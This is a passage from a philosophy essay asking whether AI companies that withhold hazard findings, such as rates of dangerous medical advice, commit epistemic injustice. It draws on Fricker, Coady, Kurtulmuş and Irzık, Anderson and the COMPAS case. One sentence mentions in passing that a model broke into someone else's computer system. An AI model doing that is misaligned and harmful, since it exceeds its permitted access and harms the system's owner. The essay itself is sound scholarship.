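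One of her examples comes from Mike and Trevor Phillips, who wrote about growing up in Britain as the children of Caribbean immigrants. They were astonished that British films about the Second World War left out the black soldiers from Africa and the Caribbean. White viewers who did not know about these soldiers could have understood if someone had told them. Mills describes a similar case, in which an unprejudiced person believes that black Americans generally had equal opportunities after slavery ended, because society has suppressed the evidence to the contrary. Fricker sees a failure of belief and evidence here rather than a hermeneutical injustice, because the shared concepts were adequate.

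Corporate secrecy about hazards usually works in the same way. Nobody needs a new concept to understand that a model broke into someone else's computer system or that a chemical damages health. On Fricker's account, even the tobacco industry's decades of suppressing evidence would not amount to hermeneutical injustice. They would not be much like white ignorance either, because the ignorance Mills describes protects the advantages of the people who are ignorant, while smokers gained nothing from their ignorance.

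Fricker does allow an overlap between the two phenomena when the suppression extends to concepts. Suppose a black community has developed concepts that capture its experience, and white people keep those concepts out of general use because they would rather not understand. Both groups then have a gap in their shared concepts, but Fricker says that only the black community suffers an injustice, because the gap works to the social advantage of white people. By the same reasoning, people exposed to an AI hazard would suffer an injustice if a company's secrecy ever deprived them of a concept, since the gap would harm them and benefit the company.

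### A harm that only the company can name

In an imaginary example, a company runs a chatbot that many people consult every day. Its analysts notice that after some months a minority of users stop making small decisions without it and grow anxious when they have to. The analysts define the pattern, name it "decision drift" and count the users who show it, but the company publishes nothing. One of these users tells her doctor that she is on her phone too much and can't think straight. The doctor has heard this complaint many times and advises her to spend less time on screens.

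This case is much closer to Wood's than the false tip is. The woman has an interest in making her experience intelligible and tries to, but her doctor draws the wrong conclusion from the words she has. The concept she needs exists, but only a few analysts have it. The company also withholds facts, such as how many people are affected and whether the chatbot is the cause. But publishing the definition alone would help her, because it would give her and her doctor a name for the problem.

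It is harder to show that marginalisation caused the gap. The woman had no part in the company's research, but neither did anyone else outside the company, however powerful. She might even be a journalist, like Rose. If being left out of the research counted as marginalisation, almost every company would marginalise almost everyone, and the term would no longer pick out any particular group.

The case fits Fricker's conditions better if someone else noticed the harm first. Fricker thinks a group can be marginalised without being oppressed. Her example is the teenagers of the early 1960s, who had little say in shared concepts and struggled to explain rock'n'roll to their parents. Suppose teenagers had been describing decision drift for years in their own slang, and doctors and reporters had attributed it to moodiness. Their marginalisation would then explain why the rest of society had no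 concept for it. The teenagers would suffer a hermeneutical injustice and, on Clanchy's view, so would the woman of thirty.

The company's secrecy would prolong that injustice without being what made it unjust, unless Fricker is wrong to rule out culprits.

### Profiling and isolation

The closest published argument concerns algorithmic profiling, in which a computer system uses inferences from people's personal data to decide, for example, which advertisements they see. In *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, Milano and Prunkl argue that profiling cuts people off from each other's experience, a condition they call epistemic fragmentation. People who each see a different version of a website cannot easily meet and compare experiences the way Wood's group could.

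Milano and Prunkl think this isolation can do harm at three stages. People may never form a concept, because nobody sees enough cases to notice a pattern. Users may form a concept that never reaches the people who make decisions, as when a social media company moderates posts using fixed categories that users cannot change. Or someone may have a concept but be unable to apply it to her own case. For example, researchers found that setting a user's gender to female in Google's advertising settings led to fewer advertisements for highly paid jobs. A woman who sees only badly paid jobs knows what sex discrimination is, but she can't tell that she is experiencing it, because she doesn't know which advertisements men see.

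Much of this carries over to AI hazards. A chatbot user sees only their own conversations, while the company may be able to search everyone's. A pattern that would be obvious across a thousand conversations may look to each user like a personal failing. Milano and Prunkl point out that scientists, not patients, discovered that an American healthcare algorithm was underestimating the risks to Black people's health. The scientists found this by running statistical checks on a large hospital's data.

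Milano and Prunkl also discuss a whistleblower's revelation that Facebook had done internal research on the link between Instagram and mental health problems in young girls. They use the case to show that girls who know all about poses and beauty filters can still feel inadequate when they look at the pictures, not to argue that Facebook wronged the girls by keeping the research to itself. In their argument, the main source of injustice is isolation, and a company could leave its users just as isolated without hiding any particular finding.

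The example of the woman looking at job advertisements also departs from Fricker. The woman lacks a fact about what men see, which on Fricker's 2016 account is a problem of evidence. Beverley likewise reads Fricker as holding that there is no hermeneutical injustice if the necessary concept exists and something merely obscures it.

Milano and Prunkl also call fragmentation unjust largely because it falls hardest on disadvantaged groups, whereas Fricker and Clanchy ask what caused the gap. Milano and Prunkl partly bridge this difference by arguing that groups are marginalised when a system's training data about them is scarce or poor, because they then have less influence on what the system learns. That extension is reasonable for profiling, but it has little bearing on a safety test result that a company withholds.

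### Why Fricker keeps the concept narrow

In 2017, Fricker argued against the kind of expansion that would make the concept cover powerful companies that control what everyone else can find out. She accepted a separate, distributive kind of epistemic injustice, but she wanted to keep testimonial and hermeneutical injustice, which she now called discriminatory, "bounded and specific". She thought that unfair manipulation in general, and what she called "systemic riggings of the epistemic economy", needed names of their own. Much of what worries Ezell and Bucknall would count as rigging of this kind.

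In Fricker's view, nobody commits a discriminatory epistemic injustice "simply on purpose". In a testimonial injustice, the hearer sincerely misjudges the speaker, and in a hermeneutical injustice, the hearer sincerely fails to understand. Someone who understands but pretends not to does the speaker a different, though closely related, injustice. The company's staff would be doing this other wrong to the woman with decision drift if she complained and they pretended not to understand.

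She had a practical reason for the limit, which was to draw attention to wrongs that are easy to miss because well-meaning people commit them. If hermeneutical injustice came from bad faith, people might think they could end it through sincerity and effort, when its real cause is a group's lack of social power.

This does not make the people involved blameless. Fricker assumes that prejudiced thinking is almost always culpable to some degree. She also recognises a middle ground of denial and wilful ignorance that is "not quite on purpose". Managers who avoid commissioning a study because they half suspect what it would find are in that middle ground, so her limit excludes them less clearly than it excludes managers who hide a finished study. But they have not yet misjudged or misunderstood anyone. They would come closer to Fricker's cases if users were reporting a harm and the managers kept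 finding reasons to disregard the reports.

Fricker's argument is about which categories are useful, and she says she does not mean to play down deliberate manipulation. Her argument gives no reason to think that secrecy is a lesser wrong, but it does require anyone who wants a broader category to explain what we would gain by classing Ripley with Greenleaf.

### "The public would panic"

A company's managers might keep a hazard quiet because they believe ordinary people would panic or misunderstand. Unlike the cases of plain withholding, such secrecy would rest on a low opinion of people as knowers. Anthropic gave other reasons for leaving details out of its October report, so this does not describe that case.

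Carmona (2022), in *Engaging Epistemically with the Other*, calls this kind of wrong a "testimonial void". Someone withholds information from another person because they wrongly assume that person could not do anything useful with it as a knower. In Franco's Spain, for example, girls followed a separate curriculum that prepared them to be wives and mothers. Carmona also finds a testimonial void in *The Talented Mr Ripley*. The men agree not to tell Sherwood the sordid facts about Dickie's life because they think she needs protecting, although she already knows about that side of him. Greenleaf fails her both by not believing her and by withholding this information.

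The men keep quiet deliberately, but their low opinion of Sherwood is sincere. A company could likewise withhold information on purpose because it honestly misjudges its audience. That could satisfy Fricker's limit on intention, since she requires only the misjudgement to be sincere.

Fricker also requires the managers' assumption to be a prejudice. In her central cases, a disparaging stereotype of a social group resists counter-evidence because of "an ethically bad affective investment", such as contempt (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). "Lay people" is an odd group because it includes nearly everyone, but Fricker counted even philosophers of science as a social group, and her general definition does not require identity prejudice. A prejudice against non-experts would probably be incidental, unless it was about class or education.

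Resistance to evidence is the harder condition to meet. A manager who has watched people misread risk figures may wrongly conclude that most people would, but that is an honest mistake, like Solomon's belief about women before he went to university. It becomes a prejudice if the manager holds on to it despite evidence against it. The Philadelphia police provide a little such evidence, since they reacted to the news by checking their records and criticising the delay, though a police department is hardly typical of the public.

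Carmona's proposed remedy suggests that talking to the people concerned is a better check. In one of Carmona's examples, a physics teacher doubts that the only girl in his class has understood her group's project, so he asks her a question, and her answer shows that she has. A company could show a draft disclosure to a few dozen users and ask what they took it to mean. If it tests everything else about its products but not this, its managers are protecting their assumption from the evidence.

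Companies may also have a motive to protect the belief that people cannot cope with the truth, because it spares them an embarrassing disclosure. This motive is less clearly an ethically bad investment than contempt would be. Wanting to protect sales is self-serving, but it need not involve ill will towards the people kept ignorant.

Expecting people to panic is also different from expecting them to misunderstand. A theatre manager who decides not to shout "fire" may think the audience would understand the warning but crush one another at the exits. That prediction about crowds doesn't insult anyone as a knower, whereas believing that people would misunderstand a test result does, if that belief is a prejudice.

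Even then, the wrong is not testimonial injustice as Fricker defines it, because she locates the harm in how a hearer treats someone who offers knowledge. Carmona accepts that the speaker is the wrongdoer here, and that the speaker underrates the hearer's "epistemic aptness" rather than their credibility. Carmona still calls this a form of testimonial injustice, which stretches the term a long way.

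The case does fit Fricker's general definition of epistemic injustice, since people's capacity as knowers, as McGlynn describes it, includes acquiring knowledge. A company that wrongly decides people cannot reason about a danger to themselves slights them in this capacity. Secrecy can also reinforce that judgment. Carmona observes that the gaps in girls' education under Franco reinforced the prejudice that had produced them. Similarly, people who never see safety results get little practice in reading them.

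All of this depends on the managers being sincere. Suppose one company hides a test result because its managers think the public is too ignorant to understand it. A second company hides the same result because its managers expect the public to understand it and stop using the product. The people exposed know equally little in both cases, and the second company's motive is probably worse, but only the first company underrates anyone as a knower. The second is in Ripley's position, and so, presumably, were the tobacco companies, which had good reason to fear that smokers would understand the evidence.

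Outsiders will often be unable to tell the two companies apart, because the second also has an incentive to say that the public would panic.

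## Is an unfair distribution of hazard knowledge an epistemic injustice?

A company that hides a test result leaves the people exposed to the hazard just as ignorant, whatever its reason. Some philosophers think this ignorance can itself be an epistemic injustice. On their view, people suffer a distributive epistemic injustice when they get less than their fair share of an epistemic good, such as information or education, though it is hard to say what a fair share is.

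### Coady's argument and Fricker's concession

When Fricker set aside the distribution of information in 2007, she called it largely incidental that the good being distributed was an epistemic one. David Coady disagreed in *Two concepts of epistemic injustice* (2010). He developed his view through a critique of Alvin Goldman, who assesses social institutions by how well they lead people to true beliefs. Bai (2020), in *Epistemic Injustice and Scientific Knowledge Distribution*, explains that Coady accepted one of Goldman's main claims, that knowledge, meaning true belief about things that interest us, is a good that can't be reduced to happiness or any other non-epistemic value. If so, its distribution can be unjust in its own right, much as the distribution of money can. For example, doctors who hide a diagnosis from a patient would deprive her of something even if her ignorance never made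 her sicker.

Irzık and Kurtulmuş point out in *Distributive Epistemic Justice in Science* that Coady explicitly left the question of which distributions are just outside the scope of his paper.

Fricker accepted the new category in her 2013 article *Epistemic justice as a condition of political freedom?*, describing it as "the unfair distribution of epistemic goods such as education or information". In 2017 she credited Coady and explained that someone who gets too little of such a good is wronged as an epistemic subject, which is all her general definition of epistemic injustice had required.

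She doubted that the distributive model could explain her own two kinds of injustice. In a 2008 paper quoted in Mudd and Bobadilla's *Towards a Capabilities-Based Conception of Distributive Epistemic Justice*, she wrote that patterns of distribution may reflect discrimination but come "after the fact", and that she wanted to describe the discrimination itself.

Coady disagreed again in *Epistemic injustice as distributive injustice* (2017). In 2010 he had treated distributive injustice and Fricker's kind as separate concepts in some tension with each other, but he now argued that all the forms Fricker describes are distributive, or at least that it helps to treat them that way. On this view, testimonial injustice is an unfair distribution of credibility, and hermeneutical injustice involves unequal access to the making of shared meanings. Herbert Greenleaf gave Marge Sherwood less than her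 share of credibility, and women in Carmita Wood's time had less than their share of influence over the concepts everyone used.

Fricker and Coady are closer than this exchange suggests. Fricker wrote in a footnote that she did not mean her division to be deep or exclusive, since most cases of one kind have aspects of the other. The remaining dispute is about how closely a company's silence resembles the jury's disbelief of Tom Robinson. Coady puts both under a single heading, while Fricker thinks they share only the general definition. On either view, withholding information can be an epistemic injustice if it leaves people with too little, though some philosophers doubt that the wrong is distinctively epistemic.

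This makes the distributive kind the easiest to apply to the AI case. It requires no disbelieved speaker, no missing concept and no prejudice. Mudd and Bobadilla argue that powerful people often leave others in ignorance or error for financial or political gain, and that prejudice about social identity may play no part in it. The tobacco companies, which fitted neither of Fricker's original kinds, fit this one. But the whole argument now depends on what "fair" means, which neither Coady nor Fricker explained.

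### Which knowledge people have a claim to

The political philosopher Faik Kurtulmuş and the philosopher of science Gürol Irzık have tried to supply the missing explanation in *Justice in the Distribution of Knowledge*. They start from what people need knowledge for: to decide how to live, to carry out their plans and to take part in democracy. Nobody can acquire most of this knowledge alone, so people depend on what Kurtulmuş and Irzık call the epistemic basic structure, the institutions that most affect what people are able to find out. Examples are schools, universities, the news media, public libraries and government research agencies.

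These institutions must produce knowledge through well-conducted research, disseminate it in a form that people can obtain and understand, and give people enough education to evaluate it. If the way a society organises these institutions systematically leaves someone without the opportunity to learn what she needs, she suffers an injustice. The theory requires only the opportunity, so a person who ignores a clear and accessible warning has no complaint.

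Many gaps in people's knowledge are not unjust. Nobody is owed an account of how black holes form, or a report on whether it is raining when they can look out of the window. Kurtulmuş and Irzık also exclude the case of a factory owner who wants to know how to make a gadget more cheaply. That knowledge is a private good, because it is worth less to her once her competitors have it, and she can pay for the research and earn the money back. Someone who wants to know whether a pollutant is dangerous loses nothing when others know too, and can't earn back the cost of the research.

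Hazard information about AI is usually like knowledge of the pollutant. Most people exposed to the hazard will never have asked about it, but this does not defeat their claim, because Kurtulmuş and Irzık count questions that people would care about if they thought of them or knew certain other facts. This account therefore avoids a problem that arose with hermeneutical injustice, where the victims of a well-kept secret had no experience they were trying to explain.

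A distribution of knowledge can be fair without being equal. In *The Epistemic Basic Structure*, Kurtulmuş builds on John Rawls's theory of justice, which covers how a society should distribute "primary goods", the things people need whatever their plans in life. He argues that knowledge should count as a primary good and that people should have an equal opportunity to acquire the knowledge they need, unless there are overriding reasons for inequality. One such reason is an efficient division of labour. A company's engineers can fairly know far more about a model than its users do, as long as the users can learn the part that matters to them.

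New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina shows why the amount of information each group gets is a poor guide to fairness. The US Environmental Protection Agency tested about 1,800 soil and sediment samples for almost 200 contaminants. It tested more in poorer, disproportionately African American neighbourhoods, partly because they contained known waste sites. Irzık and Kurtulmuş think a fair distribution would have let every resident find out whether it was safe to go home, and they do not conclude that the agency wronged the richer neighbourhoods by testing them less.

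By that standard, the testing failed many people. The agency took no samples in some areas and stopped after one round in others. It also had no peer-reviewed research on the cancer risk of 70% of the contaminants it found. Irzık and Kurtulmuş allow that a city might reasonably decide that finding out would cost too much. They think the residents would then be due some compensation, because a claim of justice still has some force when a stronger one outweighs it.

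They also recognise epistemic bad luck. Some facts are hard to discover, and researchers make mistakes in good faith. Ignorance of a hazard is therefore not an injustice when nobody could yet have identified it, but it may be one when a company could have investigated, because the theory covers how knowledge is produced as well as how it is released.

### Applying the account to one estimate

Suppose a company sells an AI assistant that many people ask about medicines. The company's safety team estimates that one in 2,000 conversations about combining medicines contains advice that could seriously injure anyone who followed it. When the user writes in Vietnamese, the estimate is one in 500. The company publishes neither estimate.

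According to Irzık and Kurtulmuş, there is a reason of justice to provide knowledge whenever it would help protect an interest that justice already gives society a reason to protect. Health is such an interest, and warning users about a hazard would help them protect it. Other concerns, such as security, can outweigh this reason, but publishing how often an assistant gives bad medical advice is unlikely to help an attacker.

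Ordinary users would need very little information. Irzık and Kurtulmuş think that citizens mostly need condensed knowledge, such as "Smoking causes lung cancer", rather than the research behind it. The company could tell users that the assistant sometimes gives dangerous advice about combining medicines, that it does so more often in Vietnamese, and that they should check with a pharmacist. To be accessible, the warning should appear where people ask their questions and in the language they use.

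The warning must still rest on research that applies to the people who rely on it. In 1989 a study of 22,071 men concluded that low doses of aspirin reduced the risk of heart disease in those over fifty. As Kurtulmuş recounts, a study that included women did not appear until 2005, and it found that only women over sixty-five would benefit. Similarly, a company that tested its assistant only in English would have no reliable warning to give its Vietnamese-speaking users.

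Doctors and medicines regulators would need much more, including the test methods, the error rates for particular drugs and the uncertainty in the estimate. Irzık and Kurtulmuş call the fair provision of knowledge to citizens "primary" distributive epistemic justice, and the provision of knowledge to those who serve them "secondary". How much each group needs to know depends on who protects users. If a regulator checked every answer before users saw it, users would need a warning less. Nobody does this, so users have to protect themselves.

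An individual can do almost nothing about the danger that a model will help someone build a biological weapon. Officials therefore need the details of any estimate of that risk, while citizens need enough information to judge whether the officials' response is adequate. Laws that send incident reports mainly to officials, such as California's SB 53, thus suit this hazard better than the medical one.

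Irzık and Kurtulmuş also admit that when officials commit or fail to remedy an injustice because they lack scientific knowledge, the people who suffer from it are not wronged as knowers. The two philosophers still call the injustice epistemic, because a lack of knowledge explains it. But if a company misled only the regulator about a danger that patients could do nothing about, the harm to patients would not meet Fricker's general definition.

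A company can also deprive people of an estimate by setting the standard of proof too high. Irzık and Kurtulmuş observe that if scientists demand very strong evidence before they call a chemical harmful, officials are less likely to restrict it. Similarly, a safety team that waits until it is nearly certain before reporting a hazard avoids raising a false alarm, but in the meantime the company's users run the risk, and the company may sincerely say that it has no confirmed hazard to report.

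It is less clear that the company itself owes anyone the estimate. The theory applies to institutions and their combined effects, and it does not require each researcher to work out what would best serve justice. Kurtulmuş and Irzık include search engines in their lists of institutions, but not AI companies. By their own criterion, though, a developer should probably count, because it has more influence than any university over what people can learn about its unreleased tests.

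Even then, a single delay, such as the nine days Anthropic took to tell the Philadelphia police about the false tip, would hardly amount to a systematic lack of opportunity, but a standing practice of withholding such information might. Irzık and Kurtulmuş hold that the tobacco industry's campaign contributed to distributive injustice by leaving smokers in doubt and by delaying action in Congress and the courts. A company can therefore help to bring about the injustice even though the theory is a standard for judging the system as a whole.

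### Being able to use a warning, and to answer it

Mudd and Bobadilla think access to information is the wrong thing to measure. They draw on the economist Amartya Sen, who argued that justice should be about people's capabilities, meaning their real freedom to do and be what they have reason to value. People with the same resources can have very different capabilities. For example, a free public library is of little value to someone whose circumstances prevent her from ever using it.

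Fricker sketched her own capabilities view in 2015. She proposed that everyone should be able to contribute information and interpretations to the common stock, at least to the level that equal standing as a citizen requires. Mudd and Bobadilla agree but object that she says nothing about who can draw on that stock. They add the capability of "epistemic retrieval", which covers finding information, understanding it, weighing evidence and knowing whom to trust. A person with this capability can recognise when she needs to know something and find it out.

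They also use the philosopher Martha Nussbaum's distinction between internal and combined capabilities. An internal capability is a trained ability, and it becomes a combined capability when outside conditions allow the person to use it. Poor schooling prevents people from developing the internal capability to assess a risk, while secrecy can stop people who already have that capability from using it. A pharmacist who uses the assistant may be excellent at judging evidence about drug interactions, but she cannot judge the assistant's record if the company keeps it secret.

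For the medical estimate, this view would require more than an accurate notice. The company would have to find out whether users understood what "one in 500" meant for them and whether they had anyone else to ask. Telling users to consult a pharmacist would not be enough if they had none nearby, and the company might have to offer a telephone line or stop the assistant from answering such questions. To let users contribute to the estimate, the company would also need a way for them to report dangerous answers, and staff who took those reports seriously when revising it.

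The gap between the two accounts is smaller than Mudd and Bobadilla suggest, because Kurtulmuş and Irzık already require that people have the education to understand what they are told. Mudd and Bobadilla's more distinctive demand is that people be able to contribute knowledge as well as receive it. Irzık and Kurtulmuş give even this some support when they discuss the sheep farmers of Cumbria, in England, after the Chernobyl disaster. Government scientists disregarded what the farmers knew about local conditions and the behaviour of sheep, and so misunderstood how the fallout would affect farming there. Irzık and Kurtulmuş see the main harm as everyone ending up with worse knowledge, while Mudd and Bobadilla think each person is also owed the ability to contribute.

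In another respect, the capabilities view is less demanding, since it requires only that everyone reach a minimum level of epistemic agency. Each society should set that minimum through public debate, and the view provides no objection to inequality above it. Without seeing the estimate, a user who can easily call her doctor may still be above the minimum, while a user whose only source of medical advice is the assistant may be below it. On this view, withholding the estimate could then wrong the second user but not the first. Mudd and Bobadilla accept that it might still be unjust in both cases under other principles of justice.

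Kurtulmuş doubts that anyone can set such a minimum in a principled way, since it would mean deciding which facts people must know and how certain they must be. Leaving the decision to public debate avoids that difficulty, but the public cannot decide that everyone should know about a particular hazard if only the company has heard of it. People could still agree on a general rule, for example that they must be able to learn of serious dangers in the products they use.

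### Information is not scarce until someone hides it

Fricker argues that credibility is not a good to be distributed, because it is not scarce. This seems to count against all these accounts, because information is not naturally scarce either. If the company tells one user about the dangerous advice, no other user knows any less, so there may seem to be nothing to distribute.

Philosophers dispute Fricker's claim even about credibility. In *Credibility and the Distribution of Epistemic Goods* (2018), Jennifer Lackey argues that matching credibility to the evidence does not rule out testimonial injustice, including a kind she calls distributive. Even if Fricker is right, her argument depends on the evidence determining how much credibility a hearer should give each speaker. No comparable standard determines how much each user should know about a company's products, so we need a theory of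 justice to answer that question even when information is plentiful.

Users have a stronger claim to the estimate because the company's secrecy is what makes it scarce. A surgeon with only one kidney available for transplant can tell a patient that giving it to her would mean refusing someone else. The company can't say this, because every user could have the estimate at once. It can say that testing, translation and explanation cost money, or that the news would hurt its sales. These financial concerns may be reasons against disclosure, but they don't show that giving the estimate to one user would mean refusing another.

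Some knowledge does lose value as it spreads. Kurtulmuş calls knowledge a positional good in politics, because a person's influence depends on how much she knows relative to others. When legislators consider new rules for medical chatbots, a company that alone knows how often its chatbot fails has an advantage over them and over campaigners. The company might resist publishing its estimate of the failure rate partly because doing so would reduce this advantage, and democracy might require publication for the same reason.

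But the users' basic grievance is that they lack knowledge they need, and they would have this grievance even if nobody else knew more. If they objected only to inequality, the company could answer them by deleting the estimate, or by never making one, because everyone would then be equally ignorant. Equal ignorance would satisfy neither account. Kurtulmuş and Irzık require institutions to produce the knowledge that people need, and Mudd and Bobadilla set a minimum that equal ignorance would not meet.

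Influence over research is scarce. *Epistemic Equality* describes participation in a community's production of knowledge, and influence over it, as a limited good that the community should distribute justly. The paper offers no exact formula, but recommends including disempowered groups, experts without official recognition and other people with a stake in the outcome, alongside recognised experts. A safety team can run only so many tests, so spending more time on questions in English leaves less for questions in Vietnamese. Publishing the results afterwards gives Vietnamese speakers information but no say in how the team divided its time.

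### Rights to know about AI

A claim to information can also be a right. A patient has a right to her own test results regardless of how much other patients know about theirs, so a right avoids the problem of equal ignorance. The philosopher Lani Watson defends epistemic rights, which are rights to goods such as information, knowledge and truth. Mudd and Bobadilla list her 2021 work among the broadly Rawlsian accounts.

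Epistemic rights would cover the medical estimate if people have a right to information relevant to their safety and the company has a matching duty to provide it. The company's duty is harder to establish, because the state alone might have to fulfil a user's right to know about dangerous products, either by testing them itself or by making companies disclose what they find.

Hantula, Vahti and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of epistemic rights directly to AI in *Epistemic rights in the age of artificial intelligence*, a memo published in April for the Finnish fund Sitra. They adapt a framework by the communication scholar Hannu Nieminen and propose that everyone should have equal access to "relevant and truthful information" about how AI is developed and used, and equal opportunities to understand it. They also propose that people should have an equal say in public decisions about AI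 and be able to form their opinions about it without coercion or manipulation.

The right of access fairly clearly covers hazard information, although the memo does not single it out. Hantula and colleagues say that different groups need enough information, in the right form, to judge how far they can trust a model for a particular purpose. Someone deciding whether to ask an assistant about her medicines needs this information. Hantula and colleagues also want independent researchers to have better access, which would let outsiders check the company's estimate.

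The other rights matter too. The memo describes a citizens' panel in Belgium that made recommendations on AI with help from experts. A similar panel could debate whether one dangerous conversation in 2,000 is acceptable, but only if it knew the figure.

The framework is weaker as a test of when secrecy is unjust. It has no criterion for what makes information relevant and no rule for cases where a company has a good reason to withhold it. Many of its recommendations for AI developers are things they "could" do, and Hantula and colleagues present the framework as a starting point for discussion. It supports the users' claim to the estimate but does not show how strong that claim is.

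"Access injustice" has a narrower meaning than the problem of withheld hazard information, which its name might suggest. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) first define it as unequal access to information that generative AI helps to bring about. They then explain that they mean cases where an AI system denies people knowledge because of bias about their identity or a failure to recognise it. One of their examples comes from a study in which researchers asked GPT-3.5 about deaths in particular airstrikes. The model gave lower average figures in Turkish than in Kurmanji, a Kurdish language, for an attack on alleged Kurdish militants, and higher figures in Arabic than in Hebrew for Israeli airstrikes.

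Kay and colleagues argue that speakers of less widely supported languages get different information because developers have given those languages low priority. This fits part of the medical example. If the assistant gives Vietnamese speakers worse advice because its developer neglected their language, they suffer an access injustice. The company's silence about the error rates is different because it leaves English speakers uninformed too. The silence would be closer to an access injustice if the assistant, when asked how reliable it was, warned users in English but not in Vietnamese.

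## Can rules and institutions make the secrecy an epistemic injustice?

The company with the medical estimate kept information to itself. Outsiders could know just as little about a hazard even if nobody had decided to hide it, because laws and markets can also stop them from finding out. An injustice of this kind is structural, meaning rules and institutions produce it without any particular agent committing it.

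### The list that nobody updates

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson (2012), in *Epistemic Justice as a Virtue of Social Institutions*, distinguishes structural injustices from transactional ones. A transactional injustice occurs in an exchange between people, as when Herbert Greenleaf dismisses Marge Sherwood's suspicion. Fricker had proposed that individuals learn to be fairer listeners. Anderson replies that this is not enough, and that the systems a society uses to gather and assess testimony must also be just.

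Fricker gives an example she credits to Anderson. A court has long used an outdated list of expert witnesses, through no one's fault. The same white men testify in case after case, and the court never calls the experts whom an up-to-date list would add, so nobody has had the chance to disbelieve them.

Fricker accepts that this is a pre-emptive testimonial injustice, and she calls the old list a "structural prejudice". But she thinks we can understand such cases only by relating them to possible exchanges between people. If one of the missing experts spoke up in court uninvited and met with prejudice, the injustice would become transactional as well as structural.

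According to Christman's *Comments on Elizabeth Anderson* (2012), Anderson describes three areas in which individuals may behave innocently and still produce unfair results. People can have unequal access to the markers of credibility, favour their own group, or come to share the outlook of those they spend time with. The first is the most useful here. In one of Anderson's examples, a listener doubts a speaker's judgement on a technical question because the speaker uses non-standard grammar. Grammar may be a fair guide to education, and the speaker might even judge others by it too. The injustice began earlier, when society denied the speaker's group decent schools.

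### How an outsider fails to find a hazard

Structural power, which Fricker defines as power that no particular agent exercises, could affect AI research in a similar way. For example, a university pharmacologist might suspect that a popular AI assistant gives dangerous advice about combining medicines, even though nobody at the company that makes it wants to hide this.

Her first obstacle is that the company owns the model and the records of what people ask it. She can put her own questions to the assistant and may learn a good deal that way. Researchers needed no special access to compare GPT-3.5's answers about airstrikes in different languages. But she cannot see how real users describe their medicines, what they forget to mention or how often they receive bad advice.

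She also lacks computing power and staff. If one conversation in 2,000 contains dangerous advice, she would need to run and check about 20,000 conversations to find ten examples. The company can do this on its own machines, whereas she has to pay for it from a grant. An automatic filter might also suspend her account, because thousands of questions about dangerous drug combinations look like they come from someone planning a poisoning. She could not afford to build a comparable model herself.

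She therefore asks the company for its test results. Under US federal law, information is a trade secret only if it is valuable because others do not know it and its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. The company's lawyers treat all internal results as confidential because casual sharing could weaken legal protection for the valuable ones. An engineer wants to help but has signed a confidentiality agreement. The law protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to officials to report a suspected violation of the law, but a chatbot's bad advice may not violate any law.

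A senior manager could still release the results. But the company's competitors publish nothing, so its assistant would look uniquely dangerous even if theirs were worse. Managers at every company might be happy to publish if the others did, but none wants to go first.

The pharmacologist takes a handful of alarming answers to a regulator. The regulator doesn't know how common such answers are, and so reasonably gives her warning little weight. She lacks the data that would make her credible, much as Anderson's speaker lacked standard grammar. On Fricker's account, the regulator has made an innocent mistake, but on Anderson's, the mistake can still be part of an injustice if the arrangements behind it are unjust.

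It is harder to say what is unjust about these rules than about the bad schools. Companies may have good reasons to own their models, and trade secrets help them recover what they spend on research. A better candidate for an unjust rule is one that gives the finding that a product can injure people the same protection as a cheaper way of making it. Kurtulmuş and Irzık's theory explains why this would be unjust, since people need to know about such dangers to protect themselves. The structural account therefore depends on a theory of fair distribution, but it adds an explanation of how well-meaning people can produce an unfair result.

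Fricker's requirement of a possible exchange also limits whom the account covers. The pharmacologist has a warning to give and an identifiable person discounts it, although Fricker would still look for a prejudice. Users who have never heard of the hazard have no warning to give, so the arrangements could only do them a distributive injustice.

AI companies could also produce something like the court's list. Suppose a company invites outsiders to test each new model. It drew up its list of testers when security was its main worry, so it keeps inviting the same security researchers and never thinks of asking pharmacists. Anyone in court can see who testifies, but if the company keeps its testing arrangements confidential, pharmacists will not know that there is a list that excludes them.

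Anderson proposes integration as the remedy for structural injustice because she regards social segregation as its main cause. *Resisting Epistemic Injustices* explains her view but disputes that integration is enough. Integration would bring pharmacists into the testing, but if they had to sign the same confidentiality agreement as the engineers, only a few more people would know about the hazard.

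### When a secret program outranks a person

Trade secrecy has already affected decisions about whether people stay in prison. *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies* (Symons and Alvarado, 2022) discusses Glenn Rodriguez, a New York prisoner with an excellent record of rehabilitation. The parole board refused to release him, citing his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely someone is to reoffend. Its maker treats the weight of each input as a trade secret.

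Rodriguez compared his answers and score with those of other prisoners and worked out that a single survey question had probably counted heavily against him. His supervisor agreed and wrote to ask for a new assessment, but nothing changed. The law made it hard to get more evidence. A defendant who wants to see privileged material often has to convince a judge that it could be necessary to his case before he has seen it.

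Symons and Alvarado think the system diminished people as knowers in two ways. Rodriguez could not understand how the program had judged him, which they call a hermeneutical injustice. The prison system also trusted the program over his supervisor, who knew him, and so harmed the supervisor's standing as a source of testimony.

In their second example, which is imaginary, a university dean has to decide whether to match a rival's offer to an art historian. The head of her department says that losing her would be a serious blow, but a commercial analytics program predicts no effect on the university's reputation, and the dean believes the program. The program may leave out exhibition catalogues, which matter in art history, but its methods are secret, so the department head cannot show this. If the dean had relied on a human consultant with a checklist, the department head could have challenged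 the checklist. Symons and Alvarado call the example a mild testimonial injustice.

Their theory is mainly about opacity, the difficulty of seeing how a system reaches its results. A system can be opaque because it is too complex for any person to follow, or for social reasons, including proprietary limits on access and deliberate secrecy. Symons and Alvarado say that their subject is the opacity of the technology itself, and suggest that no amount of education can overcome it. But they write in a footnote that trade secrecy is at the root of the injustice to Rodriguez.

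Concealment explains most of what goes wrong in both examples. The maker of COMPAS could presumably have told Rodriguez how much each question counted, and the analytics company could have listed the publications it included. The examples therefore support a complaint about corporate secrecy better than the claim that the technology itself is to blame.

Rodriguez probably did not suffer a hermeneutical injustice in Fricker's sense, because he lacked a fact about the scoring, which Fricker would treat as a problem of evidence. The testimonial argument extends more easily to AI hazards, but only where somebody disputes a company's claims. The pharmacologist would be in the department head's position if the regulator rejected her warning because the company's own unpublished tests had found the assistant safe.

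### Control over other people's evidence

Philosophers have proposed many other kinds of epistemic injustice, and Mollema (2025) tries to classify them in *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*. The categories specific to generative AI mostly concern how the systems affect people's knowledge, for example by spreading disinformation or misrepresenting marginalised groups. None of these covers developers that withhold what they know, but three of the general categories come close.

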